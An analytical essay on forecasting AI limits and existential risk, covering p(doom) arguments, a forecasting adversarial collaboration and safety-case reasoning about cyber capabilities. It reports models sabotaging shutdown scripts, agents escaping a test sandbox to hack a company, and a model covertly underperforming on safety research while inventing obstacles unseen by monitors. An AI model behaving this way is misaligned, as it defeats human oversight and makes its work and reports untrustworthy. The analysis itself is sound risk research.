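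Armstrong and colleagues found that predictions of when AI will arrive are generally unreliable. Of the 257 predictions about AI they collected from between 1950 and 2012, 95 gave a date for its arrival. Over a third of these put it 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were made, and experts disagreed among themselves about as much as non-experts did. Credentials didn't make the early predictions more reliable either. In the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, some of the best-qualified people in the world predicted that ten people would make a significant advance in one summer. Their plan was sensible and detailed, while Dreyfus was an outsider with no experience of computing. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the proposal should have been more reliable by every reasonable standard, but Dreyfus's predictions were more reliable.

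A 2014 paper distinguishes work that mostly needs effort from work that needs new ideas, and argues that the second kind is much harder to predict. Its example is the Riemann hypothesis, since it is unclear how anyone would predict when it will be solved. The paper suggests that if building human-level AI is similar, forecasts of its date should have much wider margins of error. The same difficulty weakens claims that AI will never do something, because people who can't predict when an idea will come have little basis for saying that it never will.

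### What the failures are evidence of

Armstrong and colleagues open their discussion with a Boeing engineer who supposedly said that nobody would ever build a plane bigger than the 247, which held ten people. People enjoy repeating such remarks. Armstrong and colleagues also mention that the law of conservation of energy predicts that no perpetual motion machine will ever work. That prediction has held through centuries of attempts by inventors, but it doesn't appear in lists of famous forecasts.

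Selective quotation can greatly distort the record. Suppose people have made 1,000 claims that AI will never do something, and 100 have failed. If writers still quote one in ten of the failed claims and one in 1,000 of the others, someone collecting quoted claims will find about ten that have failed and one that hasn't. The failure rate in the collection would be about nine in ten, when the true rate is one in ten.

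The record also depends on which words are quoted and where the claims are collected. Bar-Hillel's 1960 paper contains both "no existing or imaginable program" and "the foreseeable future", and the first makes a better story. Muehlhauser examined the 65 forecasts of human-level AI in the best-known collection and found that about 70 percent came from three sources: the earliest AI researchers, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews. The collection's compilers had links to the futurists and to the website that published most of the interviews. A search through other networks might have found quite different opinions.

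People who score predictions can also disagree about what counts as a failure. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil published many predictions about the technology of 2009. Nine volunteers working for Armstrong and colleagues judged about 42 percent true or weakly true, while a review Kurzweil commissioned counted 102 of 108 as correct. Dreyfus's supporters and critics have likewise disagreed about what counts as a failure in a single report.

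Even a complete and fairly scored record would be lopsided, because one success refutes "never" but no number of years without one can prove it. Suppose a reader gives even odds to the claim that AI will never do some task, and thinks that if the claim is false, the first success is equally likely to come at any time in the next 100 years. Ten years without a success raise the reader's credence only from 50 to about 53 percent, while one success lowers it to zero. In any group of old claims, the number that have failed can therefore only grow. The opposite claim, that AI will *eventually* do something, can be proved by a success but not refuted by a delay. Dreyfus mocked two researchers who argued that nobody had ever proved that machines couldn't reach human intelligence. He imagined a fifteenth-century alchemist saying the same about the philosopher's stone.

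The ten failed claims are also not independent pieces of evidence, so counting each failure separately would overstate the evidence. Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus, and Levy and Murnane all started from the difficulty of writing down what people know, and Hut extrapolated from programs that had the same weakness. Researchers undermined all of these arguments at once when they found ways to train large networks on examples. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament who gave very low odds to AI achievements may have shared the weakness, but they left themselves room to update.

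The record therefore supports a narrower conclusion than "whatever people say AI will never do, it will do". The reason "nobody knows how to do this" was usually true, and it justified forecasts of a decade or two quite well, but it gave almost no support to "never". Claims from principle tended to go wrong at a different step, where the speaker inferred what a machine would need in order to succeed from how people do a task, or from what it is to understand it. The ten claims aren't a random sample, so they can't show which kind fails more often.

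### Claims that still stand

Some claims of this kind still hold as of December 2026. No program can decide for every program whether it will stop, and a perceptron that meets Minsky and Papert's conditions still can't tell odd from even. Bruce Edmonds used another theorem to argue that no intelligence outperforms all others in every circumstance. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this is less of an obstacle to AI than it sounds, because an AI could still outperform every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

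The philosopher John Searle's claim that running a program is never enough for understanding also stands, in the sense that no test result could refute it. In 1980 he imagined himself in a room, following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese, a language he didn't know. He argued that even if his answers were perfect, he still wouldn't understand any Chinese. Searle was clear that this doesn't limit what a machine can do, so a safety team can't use his claim to judge whether a model could carry out an attack.

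Dreyfus's later claim has held up well. He wrote in 1992 that there was no reason to think that AI built from hand-written facts and rules could ever produce general intelligence. The leading systems of late 2026 all learn from data, and nobody has built a comparable system from hand-written facts and rules. The claim might still prove wrong one day, perhaps because an AI system writes the rules.

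Other limits are real but may be temporary. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of the 18 models they tested got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question, the average for those five fell to 86 percent. So even the best models still can't be relied on to get easy questions right every time. The research group Epoch AI reported the same month that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own employees on any task taken from its work, though two matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

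## Arguments that AI catastrophe is impossible or certain

If AI destroyed humanity, nobody would be left to record that predictions to the contrary had failed. Estimates of the chance of such a catastrophe therefore rely mostly on arguments, some of which lead to probabilities very close to 0 or 1. A person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe is usually called their "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people mean extinction by this, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. It cites estimates of 99.99 percent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a much lower estimate, with no number, from Yann LeCun.

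Lists of such estimates often put LeCun's below 0.01 percent, which seems to be other people's conversion of a comparison into a number. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, from a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, gives his view as "less likely than an asteroid". Axios quotes him as saying that any figure is a wild guess but doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in a million from an asteroid or comet and one in 1,000 from nuclear war. On Ord's figures, the asteroid comparison implies that LeCun's estimate is below 0.0001 percent, while the nuclear comparison implies only that it is well below 0.1 percent.

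### The case for a risk near zero

LeCun now runs a company called AMI Labs. His case, put together from statements he made between 2019 and October 2026, goes roughly like this:

1. AI has no instinct to survive or dominate, because it did not evolve.
2. AI improves gradually, so no system will suddenly become powerful enough to take over.
3. Engineers will build future systems that can pursue only the goals people give them, within fixed limits.
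4. The failures so far come from careless engineering, which engineers can fix.

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the claim about instincts in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even without a survival instinct. This is an example of what researchers call *instrumental convergence*, in which very different goals give a system the same reasons to stay running and gather resources. There is some evidence of such behaviour. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that several leading language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a simple task, even when instructed not to interfere. LeCun replied to Russell that only very foolish engineers would leave safeguards out of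 a powerful machine's goals. That is a fair answer, but it implies that a lack of instincts isn't enough to make AI safe without good engineering.

According to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), LeCun argued again in Seoul in October 2026 that AI advances step by step in many fields, so a superhuman AI can't suddenly appear and rule humanity. He had earlier called a "hard takeoff", in which an AI very quickly improves itself to overwhelming power, "utterly impossible". A commenter on *transcript and brief response to twitter conversation*, a post about his exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, replied that even an extremely fast takeoff was possible, though very unlikely. When AI progresses gradually overall, a particular skill can still change suddenly, as when GPT-6 Astra broke the cyber range that GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken.

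LeCun's near-certainty rests mostly on the premise about design. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he thinks human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, probably through something other than today's language models, and that built-in guardrails will make it safe by construction. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasts such systems with language models, whose safety depends on fine-tuning (extra training after the main training). If every powerful AI were safe by construction, its instincts and speed of improvement would hardly matter. But nobody has built a human-level system of this kind, so nobody has tested one. The premise also has to hold for every developer, including those who keep using language models.

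In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Yann LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the enclosures meant to isolate a system during tests, and added that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He may well be right about all of this, but if leading developers can't build a sound sandbox, that is some evidence against his assumption that they will build sound guardrails.

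LeCun often compares AI with aircraft, which careful engineering has made very safe. Airliners became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes that killed hundreds of people. The comparison works if early AI failures are similarly limited and people learn from them in time.

Many people also argue that we can always switch a dangerous system off. This works only if somebody notices the danger in time and the system has not copied itself elsewhere. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that some AI will one day try to take control. To keep the total risk of a takeover no higher than 0.01 percent, the off switch and all other defences together must work at least 999 times in 1,000. An off switch is well worth having, but the claim that it will always work needs much more support than the fact that computers can be unplugged.

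The argument from history is that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened. A detailed version, in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its research into disagreements about AI risk, is that nobody has built an AI with the full range of human abilities, a technology that could kill everyone, or supply chains that could run without people. Anyone who predicts a break with this record therefore has to explain why. The record is a good reason to start with a low probability for any particular disaster, but it doesn't settle whether to start at 1 percent or 0.01 percent, and each item on the list would stay true until someone built the thing it describes. People who worry about AI cite a different precedent, the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, but neither precedent closely matches the case of AI.

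Another common argument is that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes. *Munk AI debate*, a reply to LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, points out that this assumes the risk is tiny. If the chance of extinction within 50 years were above 10 percent, it would deserve attention whatever other harms AI was causing.

Some sceptics don't call AI catastrophe impossible, but make narrower claims that are easier to defend. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030 but accepts that AI poses many real risks. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview by Cerf (2026), Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" but declines to call the idea absurd.

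### The case for near-certain catastrophe

In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), Yampolskiy argues that people can't fully explain or predict the decisions of a system much more intelligent than they are. Such a system would keep making decisions for as long as it ran, and a single bad one could be fatal, so control would have to be perfect forever. He compares a method for achieving such control to a perpetual motion machine.

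The near-certainty comes from assuming that the chance of a fatal mistake never falls far enough. A constant chance would have to be about 8.8 percent a year to make catastrophe 99.99 percent likely within a century. At 1 percent a year, that would take more than 900 years. If the chance starts at 10 percent and halves every year, the total chance of catastrophe never rises above about 19 percent. Yampolskiy could reply that a system that keeps learning will keep finding new ways to fail, so the yearly chance won't fall this quickly. This is possible, but it is a claim about how such systems will behave, and the lack of a perfect method of control doesn't establish it. Neither does the containment theorem, which concerns only checkers that must be right about every program.

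Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, give a more detailed argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its main steps are:

1. Developers grow AI systems by training them and don't understand what the training produces.
2. A trained system ends up with goals that differ from the ones its developers wanted, much as evolution gave people a taste for sugar and people then invented artificial sweeteners.
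3. A superintelligence with such goals would have no use for humans and would take the resources they need.
4. It would win any conflict, just as a chess program beats a novice who can't say in advance which moves it will use.
5. Developers get no second try, because the first failure with a superintelligence kills everyone.

The book's conclusion is conditional on someone building a superintelligence with anything like present methods, so its title is not a forecast that everyone will die. The book calls for an international halt to prevent anyone from building such a system.

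The conclusion can be almost certain only if the steps about goals and second tries are too. Most of the goals one could describe leave no room for human beings, but developers don't choose among them at random. They train systems on human writing and reward behaviour they like. The result may still be badly wrong, but one can't show that it will be by counting possible goals.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback and shares much of the worry, gives the best reply on second tries. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepted that developers have to succeed on the first critical try but denied that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. LeCun's comparison with aircraft also depends on how much developers can learn about stronger systems from weaker ones, so his case and the book's depend partly on the same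 unsettled question.

If a reader gives each of the five steps a 90 percent probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has a probability of 59 percent. For the conclusion to reach 95 percent, each step needs a probability of about 99 percent. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the book's own website, If Anyone Builds It, collects experts' views, and several of the experts are much less sure. Shane Legg, a founder of Google DeepMind, says "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and adds that he doesn't think anybody has a good estimate.

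### Whether uncertainty rules out a tiny risk

Some writers argue that we know too little for anyone to be confident either way. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, considered a scenario in which developers build transformative AI very soon. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario below 10 percent or above 90 percent.

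Breaking the risk into steps strengthens this argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith listed six things that would all have to happen by 2070, from developers becoming able to build the relevant systems to those systems permanently disempowering humanity. He gave them probabilities between 40 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 5 percent. A sceptic who gives all six steps the same probability has to put each below about 22 percent to get a total below 0.01 percent. Someone who is unsure of every step and gives each 50 percent gets a total of about 1.6 percent.

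A sceptic can object that the answer depends on how many steps one lists. Splitting the same story into 20 steps at 50 percent each gives a risk of about one in a million. The same method can also produce a high risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, one of the worried participants wrote that "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things must go right for humanity to survive. If five things must go right and each has an 80 percent chance, the risk is 67 percent. Moderate uncertainty about the steps is compatible with almost any overall risk.

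The argument may also prove too much, since one can be "unsure" of every step in any story about an apocalypse. Another reader of the institute's summary says that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. On this view, an argument that fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records is probably too weak to be an exception.

A more modest version avoids these objections. LeCun's estimate depends on an argument that might be wrong. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that safety by design will fail, and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. The risk is then at least 0.1 percent, ten times the figure people attribute to him. He could defend a lower number by arguing that one of these probabilities is too high, but not by repeating that the design will work. Likewise, if there is even a one in 1,000 chance that Yampolskiy's argument is wrong and the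 true risk is small, his estimate of 99.99 percent is too high.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether careful discussion would bring the two sides closer to agreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week "adversarial collaboration" with 22 participants, held in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists, many of them recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Both groups read background material, argued online and held video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

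Sceptics and concerned participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Little of this small convergence came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started taking AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent, even though their median rose. At the end, the sceptics' highest forecast was 2 percent and the concerned group's lowest was 2.4 percent.

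Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and the loss of half the population, and the median concerned participant gave 40 percent. Part of the disagreement was about timing, since the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450. Some sceptics also found their own low estimates alarmingly high.

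Participants suggested about 250 events that might change people's minds by 2030, and forecast the most promising ones. The table gives each group's median probability that the event will happen, and its median risk of catastrophe if it does.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown in the wild | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
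| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| A theoretical solution to alignment that experts accept | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The question of whether evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, will find dangerous abilities in AI narrowed the disagreement between the two sides most, but Rosenberg and colleagues expect its answer to remove only about 5 percent of the disagreement between a typical pair. If evaluators find these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk rises tenfold, while the concerned group's stays at 25 percent. If they don't, the concerned group's estimate falls to about 23 percent. Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the case in which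 evaluators don't find dangerous abilities.

Apart from that, each group would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds. If the alignment researchers became much less worried, the concerned group's median would fall to 6 percent and the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. The sceptics' expected changes also have to be small, because someone who puts a risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of later putting it at 1 percent or higher.

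The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 shows that AI can solve novel mathematical problems, which both groups had thought unlikely by 2030. By their own account, this should hardly affect their views on catastrophe. Christiano, one of the five alignment researchers, is still worried. *Forbes Australia* reported that he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The evidence on whether AI can evade control is mixed. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can get out of a test environment, but the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios summarises it, found that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. The evaluators' question stays open until the end of 2030.

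The project doesn't test the theorem on the merging of opinions, which concerns people who condition on a shared and endlessly growing series of observations. These participants had eight weeks, and they mostly exchanged arguments. Bayes' rule doesn't cover that, because it assumes that people have already worked out what their evidence implies. The organisers also chose the participants because they disagreed. Nobody finished at 0 or 1 on the main question, so the forecasts don't rule out later agreement. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 would take a person from 0.12 percent to 20 percent. Three independent observations at 6 to 1 each would be enough, but the difficulty is finding observations that both sides would read that way.

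### One finding and two readers

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, from November 2026, shows how hard that can be. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra's work on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the description called the work safety research, and about 16 percent when it called the work research on making AI more capable. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. It didn't say that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

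There are several possible explanations for the drop. The model may have something like an aim of its own that conflicts with being studied or controlled. It may have learned to avoid harmful work and extended this to research that looks harmful, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Or some other side effect of training may be responsible. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, but it found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks and grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had essentially no gap.

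Suppose two readers agree that this result is twice as likely if the model has a conflicting aim as if it doesn't. The first thought there was a 50 percent chance of a conflicting aim and now thinks it is 67 percent, while the second goes from 1 percent to 2. Both have doubled the odds, as Bayes' rule requires, but the gap between them has grown from 49 percentage points to 65. The worried reader sees an early case of an AI working against its developers, while the sceptic, who already thought an engineering fault was more likely, sees one here, as LeCun did in the attack on Hugging Face.

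Researchers could distinguish between some of the explanations by varying the tasks. If the gap also appears in ethically doubtful work unrelated to AI safety, and disappears in safety work that raises no ethical doubts, a general reluctance to do harm is the better explanation. If it appears in all safety work, the conflicting aim becomes more likely.

Whatever the cause, the result counts against the claim that AI systems always do what people ask. It also bears on whether people could switch off a dangerous system, since they can't respond to behaviour their monitors miss. But doing less work on some coding tasks is far from taking over the world, and a reader who thinks it would be very hard for AI to get from one to the other can accept the finding and still consider catastrophe unlikely.

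### Whether to use the probabilities at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject attempts to put a probability on extinction from AI. They describe three ways to estimate a risk. Insurers count similar cases in the past, but no past cases resemble extinction caused by AI. Astronomers calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics, and AI has no comparable theory. The third way is personal judgement, and they think governments shouldn't base restrictive policies on judgements that nobody can check. Geoffrey Hinton has himself put the risk at 10 to 20 percent, but he agrees that such numbers are unreliable. Axios quotes him as saying that people who give them are "just giving you their gut feeling".

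A good forecasting record is only weak evidence that a forecaster's very small probabilities are accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 100 independent disasters, another gives 0.01 percent, and none of them happens. The result favours the second forecaster by a likelihood ratio of only 2.7, although their estimates differ by a factor of 100. Estimates in the adversarial collaboration also showed signs of instability. It asked almost the same question twice, about the risk if evaluators found the dangerous abilities. The median sceptic's answer was 0.25 percent when participants spent about ten minutes on the question and 1 percent when they spent about an hour.

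This is a strong objection to treating 0.12 percent or 20 percent as a measurement. It applies equally to 0.01 and 99.99 percent, so it doesn't justify ignoring the risk as tiny. Governments also have to choose a policy, even if they choose to do nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. That is sensible where such policies exist, but an expensive policy, such as a long halt to AI development, may be worthwhile if the risk is 20 percent and not if it is 0.01 percent. Bengio argues that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves serious attention because the harm would be so large, but someone still has to judge how small the probability is.

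Rough numbers also help track how one person's opinion changes over time. A sceptic who says in advance that a certain finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent shows which evidence matters to them, even if both figures are guesses.

### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes using two numbers, *Belief* and *Plausibility*. If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one side has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. The other three sides might also have stars, so its Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two numbers comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

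For an AI catastrophe, Lohn divides a total of 1 among the certainty that it will happen (C), the certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I):

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

Using both Belief and Plausibility captures a distinction that a single probability can hide. Someone with no evidence either way has a Belief of 0 in catastrophe and a Plausibility of 1, while someone with conclusive evidence that catastrophe can't happen has 0 for both. Both might say "there is no evidence that AI will kill us", but only the second could properly say "AI cannot kill us".

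Lohn applies this to the two groups in the adversarial collaboration, whose starting medians were 0.001 and 0.25. He calculates a probability from the evidence on each side, as C / (C + N). The sceptics might have C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5, which gives 0.001. The concerned group might have C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998, which gives 0.25. The two groups would then have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. Nobody asked the participants for these numbers, so this is only a possibility. Lohn thinks the concerned group probably had more Belief in catastrophe, given their arguments about more intelligent species.

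The formula for probability is the weakest part of the proposal because it doesn't account for how much is unknown. In the concerned group's case, it would produce a probability of 25 percent from evidence that covers only 0.2 percent of the question. Even for the die, it gives 1/3, while someone who thought each hidden side was equally likely to be a star or a blank would say about 42 percent.

Combining experts' estimates is also difficult. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. Their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32 percent if they are ignorant about the rest, but only 3 or 4 percent, depending on the combination rule, if they assign the rest to safety. Lohn acknowledges that the available rules can give strange and varied results, and that people may be no better at estimating Belief than at estimating probability.

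One of these rules, named after the statistician Arthur Dempster, discards the part of the evidence on which the experts contradict each other and rescales what remains. Suppose one expert is certain that catastrophe can't happen, while another is 90 percent certain that it will and assigns the remaining 10 percent to ignorance. Dempster's rule returns the first expert's view unchanged, so an opinion of "impossible" is as immovable as it is under Bayes' rule. A rule from the engineer Ronald Yager counts the contradictory evidence as ignorance instead, which gives catastrophe a Plausibility of 90 percent and a Belief of 0. This keeps the possibility open, but when two confident experts disagree, the policymaker is left with far more ignorance than either expert expressed.

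## How safety cases argue that a model cannot do harm

Developers can't run a trial of human extinction, but they can test whether a particular model helps people break into computer networks. Those who call a model safe have mostly relied on tests of this kind, often without explaining how the results support that conclusion. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out this reasoning for cyberattacks. Its template is an inability argument, meaning an argument that the system couldn't do the harm even with every safeguard removed.

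The template starts with a broad claim and works down to claims specific enough to test, mostly using two kinds of step. *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts, and *substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. Each step needs a side-claim, for example that the parts cover everything or that the two things are similar enough. Goemans and colleagues also list *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might be false or its evidence too weak.

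### From the objective to a test score

The top-level objective is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues chose not to put a number on "unacceptable" because they thought that nobody could reliably measure a frontier model against one, and that attaching test scores to a number would make the method look more rigorous than it is.

The template then divides attacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones. A developer can't test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so for these the template relies on the developer's promises to monitor the model after release, revise the safety case if something new turns up, and take the model offline in an emergency. This part of the case is not an argument that the model can't do harm. It also fails for a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public, because the developer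 can't recall the copies.

For conventional attacks, the developer describes several *risk models*, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The AI's help counts as dangerous if it raises this person's performance to that of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker.

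Testers cannot try a model on a real power grid, so the developer chooses *proxy tasks*. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set of exercises covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. To learn what score would count as dangerous, the testers need to know how non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises with only an internet search to help them.

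Finally, the testers run the model on the exercises. They may let it work alone, give it occasional hints, or watch people use it. Testing the model only through a chat window isn't enough, because a person with some technical skill could build an agent on top of it that does better than that person could by chatting with it.

| Step | What must also be true | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks to conventional and novel ones | The two kinds cover every attack | Novel attacks do harm before anyone reacts; withdrawing a product is costly |
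| Conventional attacks to risk models | The developer chose the right risk models | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| Risk model to proxy tasks | The tasks and score thresholds predict real attacks | Developers choose tasks the model does badly on; separate scores miss skills that work in combination |
| Proxy tasks to test set-ups | The set-ups cover the ways attackers would use the model | None listed |
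| Test set-up to result | Testers brought out the model's full ability | Attackers have better tools or training examples; the model holds back |

The template should examine the choice of risk models more critically. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the "easiest" attacks, reasoning that a system that can't help with those is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere. But AI abilities don't follow the human order of difficulty. Models that find new proofs still get questions wrong that people find easy. Failure at a simple attack is therefore weaker evidence about a hard one for a model than it would be for a human attacker, for whom the inference would be reasonable.

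Some side-claims have no evidence behind them. One is that the only important reasons a test might understate a model's abilities are lack of effort by testers and deliberate underperformance by the model. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this. They also point out that their claims are binary, so a claim with enough support counts as completely true. If a developer were 95 percent confident in each of five independent side-claims, the chance that all five hold would be only 77 percent. A false side-claim would make the test results weak evidence about whether the model is dangerous, though it wouldn't make the model itself dangerous.

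### Where the verb changes

Goemans and colleagues give "the AI system cannot uplift cyberattackers" as an example of an upper claim. Their example of a lower claim is that the system "did not score higher" than the apprentice baseline on the exercises for finding flaws. The change from "cannot" to "did not" happens at the last substitution, which replaces a claim about what the system is able to do in a given test set-up with a claim about what it did there. The test log proves what the system did, but inferring what it is able to do in that set-up requires assuming that it would have scored higher if it had been able to.

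*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the conditions under which it is reasonable to argue that a model cannot do harm. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, must identify strategies for causing harm and design proxy tasks that the model would have to be able to do to carry out those strategies. The model must fail those tasks even after *fine-tuning*, further training on examples of people doing them, and testers must have good reason to think that fine-tuning brings out whatever ability the model has. The model must also stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even as it learns from users or people modify it.

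Clymer and colleagues' last condition is that the red team be "sufficiently competitive" with the users, and with the AI itself, at finding ways to do harm. They don't require it to think of every strategy that matters, because they think red teams "will inevitably miss threat vectors".

A red team that is as good as the attackers at finding harmful strategies may still not be good enough, because the attackers need only one strategy that it missed. Suppose the model could carry out 20 harmful strategies. The red team and the attackers as a group each have a 90 percent chance of finding any given strategy, and all these chances are independent. For each strategy, there is a 9 percent chance that the attackers find it and the red team doesn't. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 20 is about 85 percent.

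Clymer and colleagues' main answer to the risk that testers have missed a clever strategy is a *margin of safety*. Testers also try the model on easier versions of each task and on the separate skills the task requires. If the model fails even those, a strategy nobody thought of probably wouldn't make it dangerous. Clymer and colleagues think GPT-2, for example, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they add that the margin has to be large, because it is hard to rule out that better software around a model will make it dangerous after release. This approach works for weak models, but the margin disappears for strong ones. In cybersecurity it has largely gone, since GPT-6 Astra broke AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run.

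Clymer and colleagues rated tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but gave them the lowest rating for use with more powerful systems. They thought any AI able to do half of the mental work in a large economy would probably have some of these capabilities too. Developers would then have to argue that safeguards contain the system, or that it won't do harm even though it could.

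### What 300 failures support

Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of success on every attempt at a task, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, statisticians commonly set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

If a model has no successes in *n* independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

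| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound on success rate | Expected successes in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Three hundred failures in a row support only the claim that a model's success rate is below 1 percent. A model that succeeds 0.9 percent of the time would still fail 300 times in a row about 7 percent of the time. If users made 10,000 attempts with that model, it would succeed about 90 times. To support a rate below one in ten million, testers would need about 30 million failures in a row.

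The 95 percent refers to how often the method goes wrong. If the true rate is 1 percent or more, the chance that all 300 attempts fail is less than 5 percent. A tester shouldn't necessarily be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent, because that also depends on the tester's prior. For example, a tester might start with even odds between a model that never succeeds and one that succeeds on 0.5 percent of attempts. The second model has about a 22 percent chance of failing 300 times in a row, so the failures lower the tester's credence in it only from 50 to 18 percent.

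The attempts are often not independent, either. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of ten tries at each of 30 exercises. If the model tends to solve an exercise either on most tries or never, the 300 attempts give testers little more information than one try at each exercise would. The upper bound on the share of such exercises that the model can solve is then about 10 percent.

A pass mark doesn't avoid the problem. If apprentices solve 14 of 40 exercises on average and the model solves 10, the report can truthfully state that the model did not score higher than the apprentices. But a model with the apprentices' 35 percent success rate would solve 10 or fewer about 12 percent of the time.

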